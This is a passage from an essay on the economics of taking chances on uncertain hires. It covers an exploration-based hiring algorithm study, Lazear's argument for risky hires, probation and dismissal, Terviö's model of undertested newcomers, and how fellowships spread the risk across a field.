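The company had interviewed only some of the people the algorithms chose, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how the others would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method would overstate the algorithms' performance if recruiters had screened out people for weaknesses that the data don't include. Li and colleagues could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. Applicants who got past strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters don't seem to have known anything useful that wasn't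 in the data.

A simpler comparison used only people who had been interviewed. Li and colleagues ranked them once with the exploring algorithm and once with a model of the recruiters' preferences. Of those in the top half of only the algorithm's ranking, 17% were hired, compared with 6% of those in the top half of only the recruiter model's ranking.

These results support screening by formula more than they support exploring. The standard algorithm had the higher estimated hiring rate, so over these 16 months exploration increased diversity without finding more people the company wanted. The benefits of exploring should come later, and *Hiring as Exploration* also reports simulations in which the exploring algorithm learned more effectively when the quality of applicants changed. The main outcome was whether the company hired people, not how well they did the job. Li and colleagues had performance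 ratings for only a few of those hired, and these gave some sign that the candidates the algorithms scored highly did better.

A small group that hires two people a year will never learn much about different kinds of applicant this way, but a fellowship with thousands of applications could. Either can take its risks at the interview stage, as in the study. Giving an unusual applicant a work-sample test takes a few hours, and rejecting them afterwards is far easier than dismissing them after a year.

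### When the gamble fails

The argument depends on managers acting on what they learn. In the five-year example, the group has to dismiss at least five out of eight weak hires for the risk to be worthwhile. If it dismissed only 31% of them, the rate supervisors expected in the US federal probation survey, the risky hire would be worth 45, compared with 50 for a safe one. A group that knows it avoids dismissals should hire the safe candidate, or offer the risky one a fixed-term contract that ends unless someone renews it.

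Dismissal limits how long a bad hire does damage but can't undo what has already been done. The risky candidate's advantage disappears if a weak hire also costs the group 12 in the first year, for instance by driving away a colleague, or if the risky candidate brings an extra 1% chance of a leak that would cost 600. Lazear's argument therefore supports taking a chance on someone whose ability is uncertain, but not on someone whose honesty or discretion is in doubt.

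Mentoring is often the scarcest resource in a small group. If a senior researcher can supervise only one newcomer at a time, a failed hire uses up a year of mentoring, and the replacement needs another year. The example also assumes that a safe candidate will still be available a year later. If good candidates are rare, the group may not find another after turning one down.

Finally, the employer's option to end the job is a risk for the candidate, especially one who has to leave a secure post. Loh (1994), in *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism*, found in a 1982 survey of American employers that people who took jobs with a probationary period tended to be more efficient and less likely to quit than people who took jobs without one. Loh's explanation is that workers who doubt they will last don't apply. That helps an employer who wants reliable staff, but probation may put off the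 uncertain candidates whom Lazear's argument favours. The group can afford to share the risk by offering severance pay. In the example, a payment of 3 costs 1.5 on average and leaves three quarters of the advantage.

### Finding talent for other employers

Lazear's argument also requires that the first employer has an advantage over its rivals. The employer might know things about its staff that rivals don't, or the staff might find it costly to move. Part of what makes a person good must also be specific to that employer. If the uncertainty is only about general ability, rivals will bid up the pay of anyone who proves excellent, and the employer that took the risk gains nothing. The banking chapter suggests that a company avoid publicising its best staff. Research groups can hardly do that, because their staff publish under their own names.

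The economist Marko Terviö modelled an industry under these conditions. Newcomers stand to gain from a trial if they turn out to be stars, but most can't afford to pay for one by working for very little. Employers therefore try too few newcomers and keep rehiring experienced people of modest ability, who earn more as a result.

*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* reports evidence of this from four decades of performance data in one such market. More than a fifth of the experienced workers hired had already shown less ability than the average recent newcomer. That average covers only newcomers who were hired, so it may not apply to the next untried applicant. But a newcomer could also turn out to be much better than average, which makes it harder to justify hiring a worker known to be weaker.

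A nonprofit that wants progress in a whole field should also count the gains to other groups. If a proven star in the example always leaves after a year for another group working on the same problem, the first group replaces him with a safe hire and ends up with 48, a loss of 2. The second group gets 14 a year from him instead of 10 from a safe hire, which is worth 8 on average over the remaining four years. The field still gains 6, although part of this goes to the star if the second group pays him more.

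The gamble is worth less if stars leave the field. With the same numbers, it breaks even when a quarter of the stars who leave still do work that the first group values. The gain is also smaller if another employer would soon have discovered the same person, because the first group then only made the discovery happen sooner.

An individual research group has a limited budget and its own agenda, so it may be unable to absorb repeated losses on risky hires for the benefit of others. Funders of the whole field can better afford these losses. Fellowships such as MATS already work this way, trying out many newcomers whom other organisations may then hire. They also avoid most of the difficulty of dismissing people, because a fellowship ends on a fixed date however well the fellow did.
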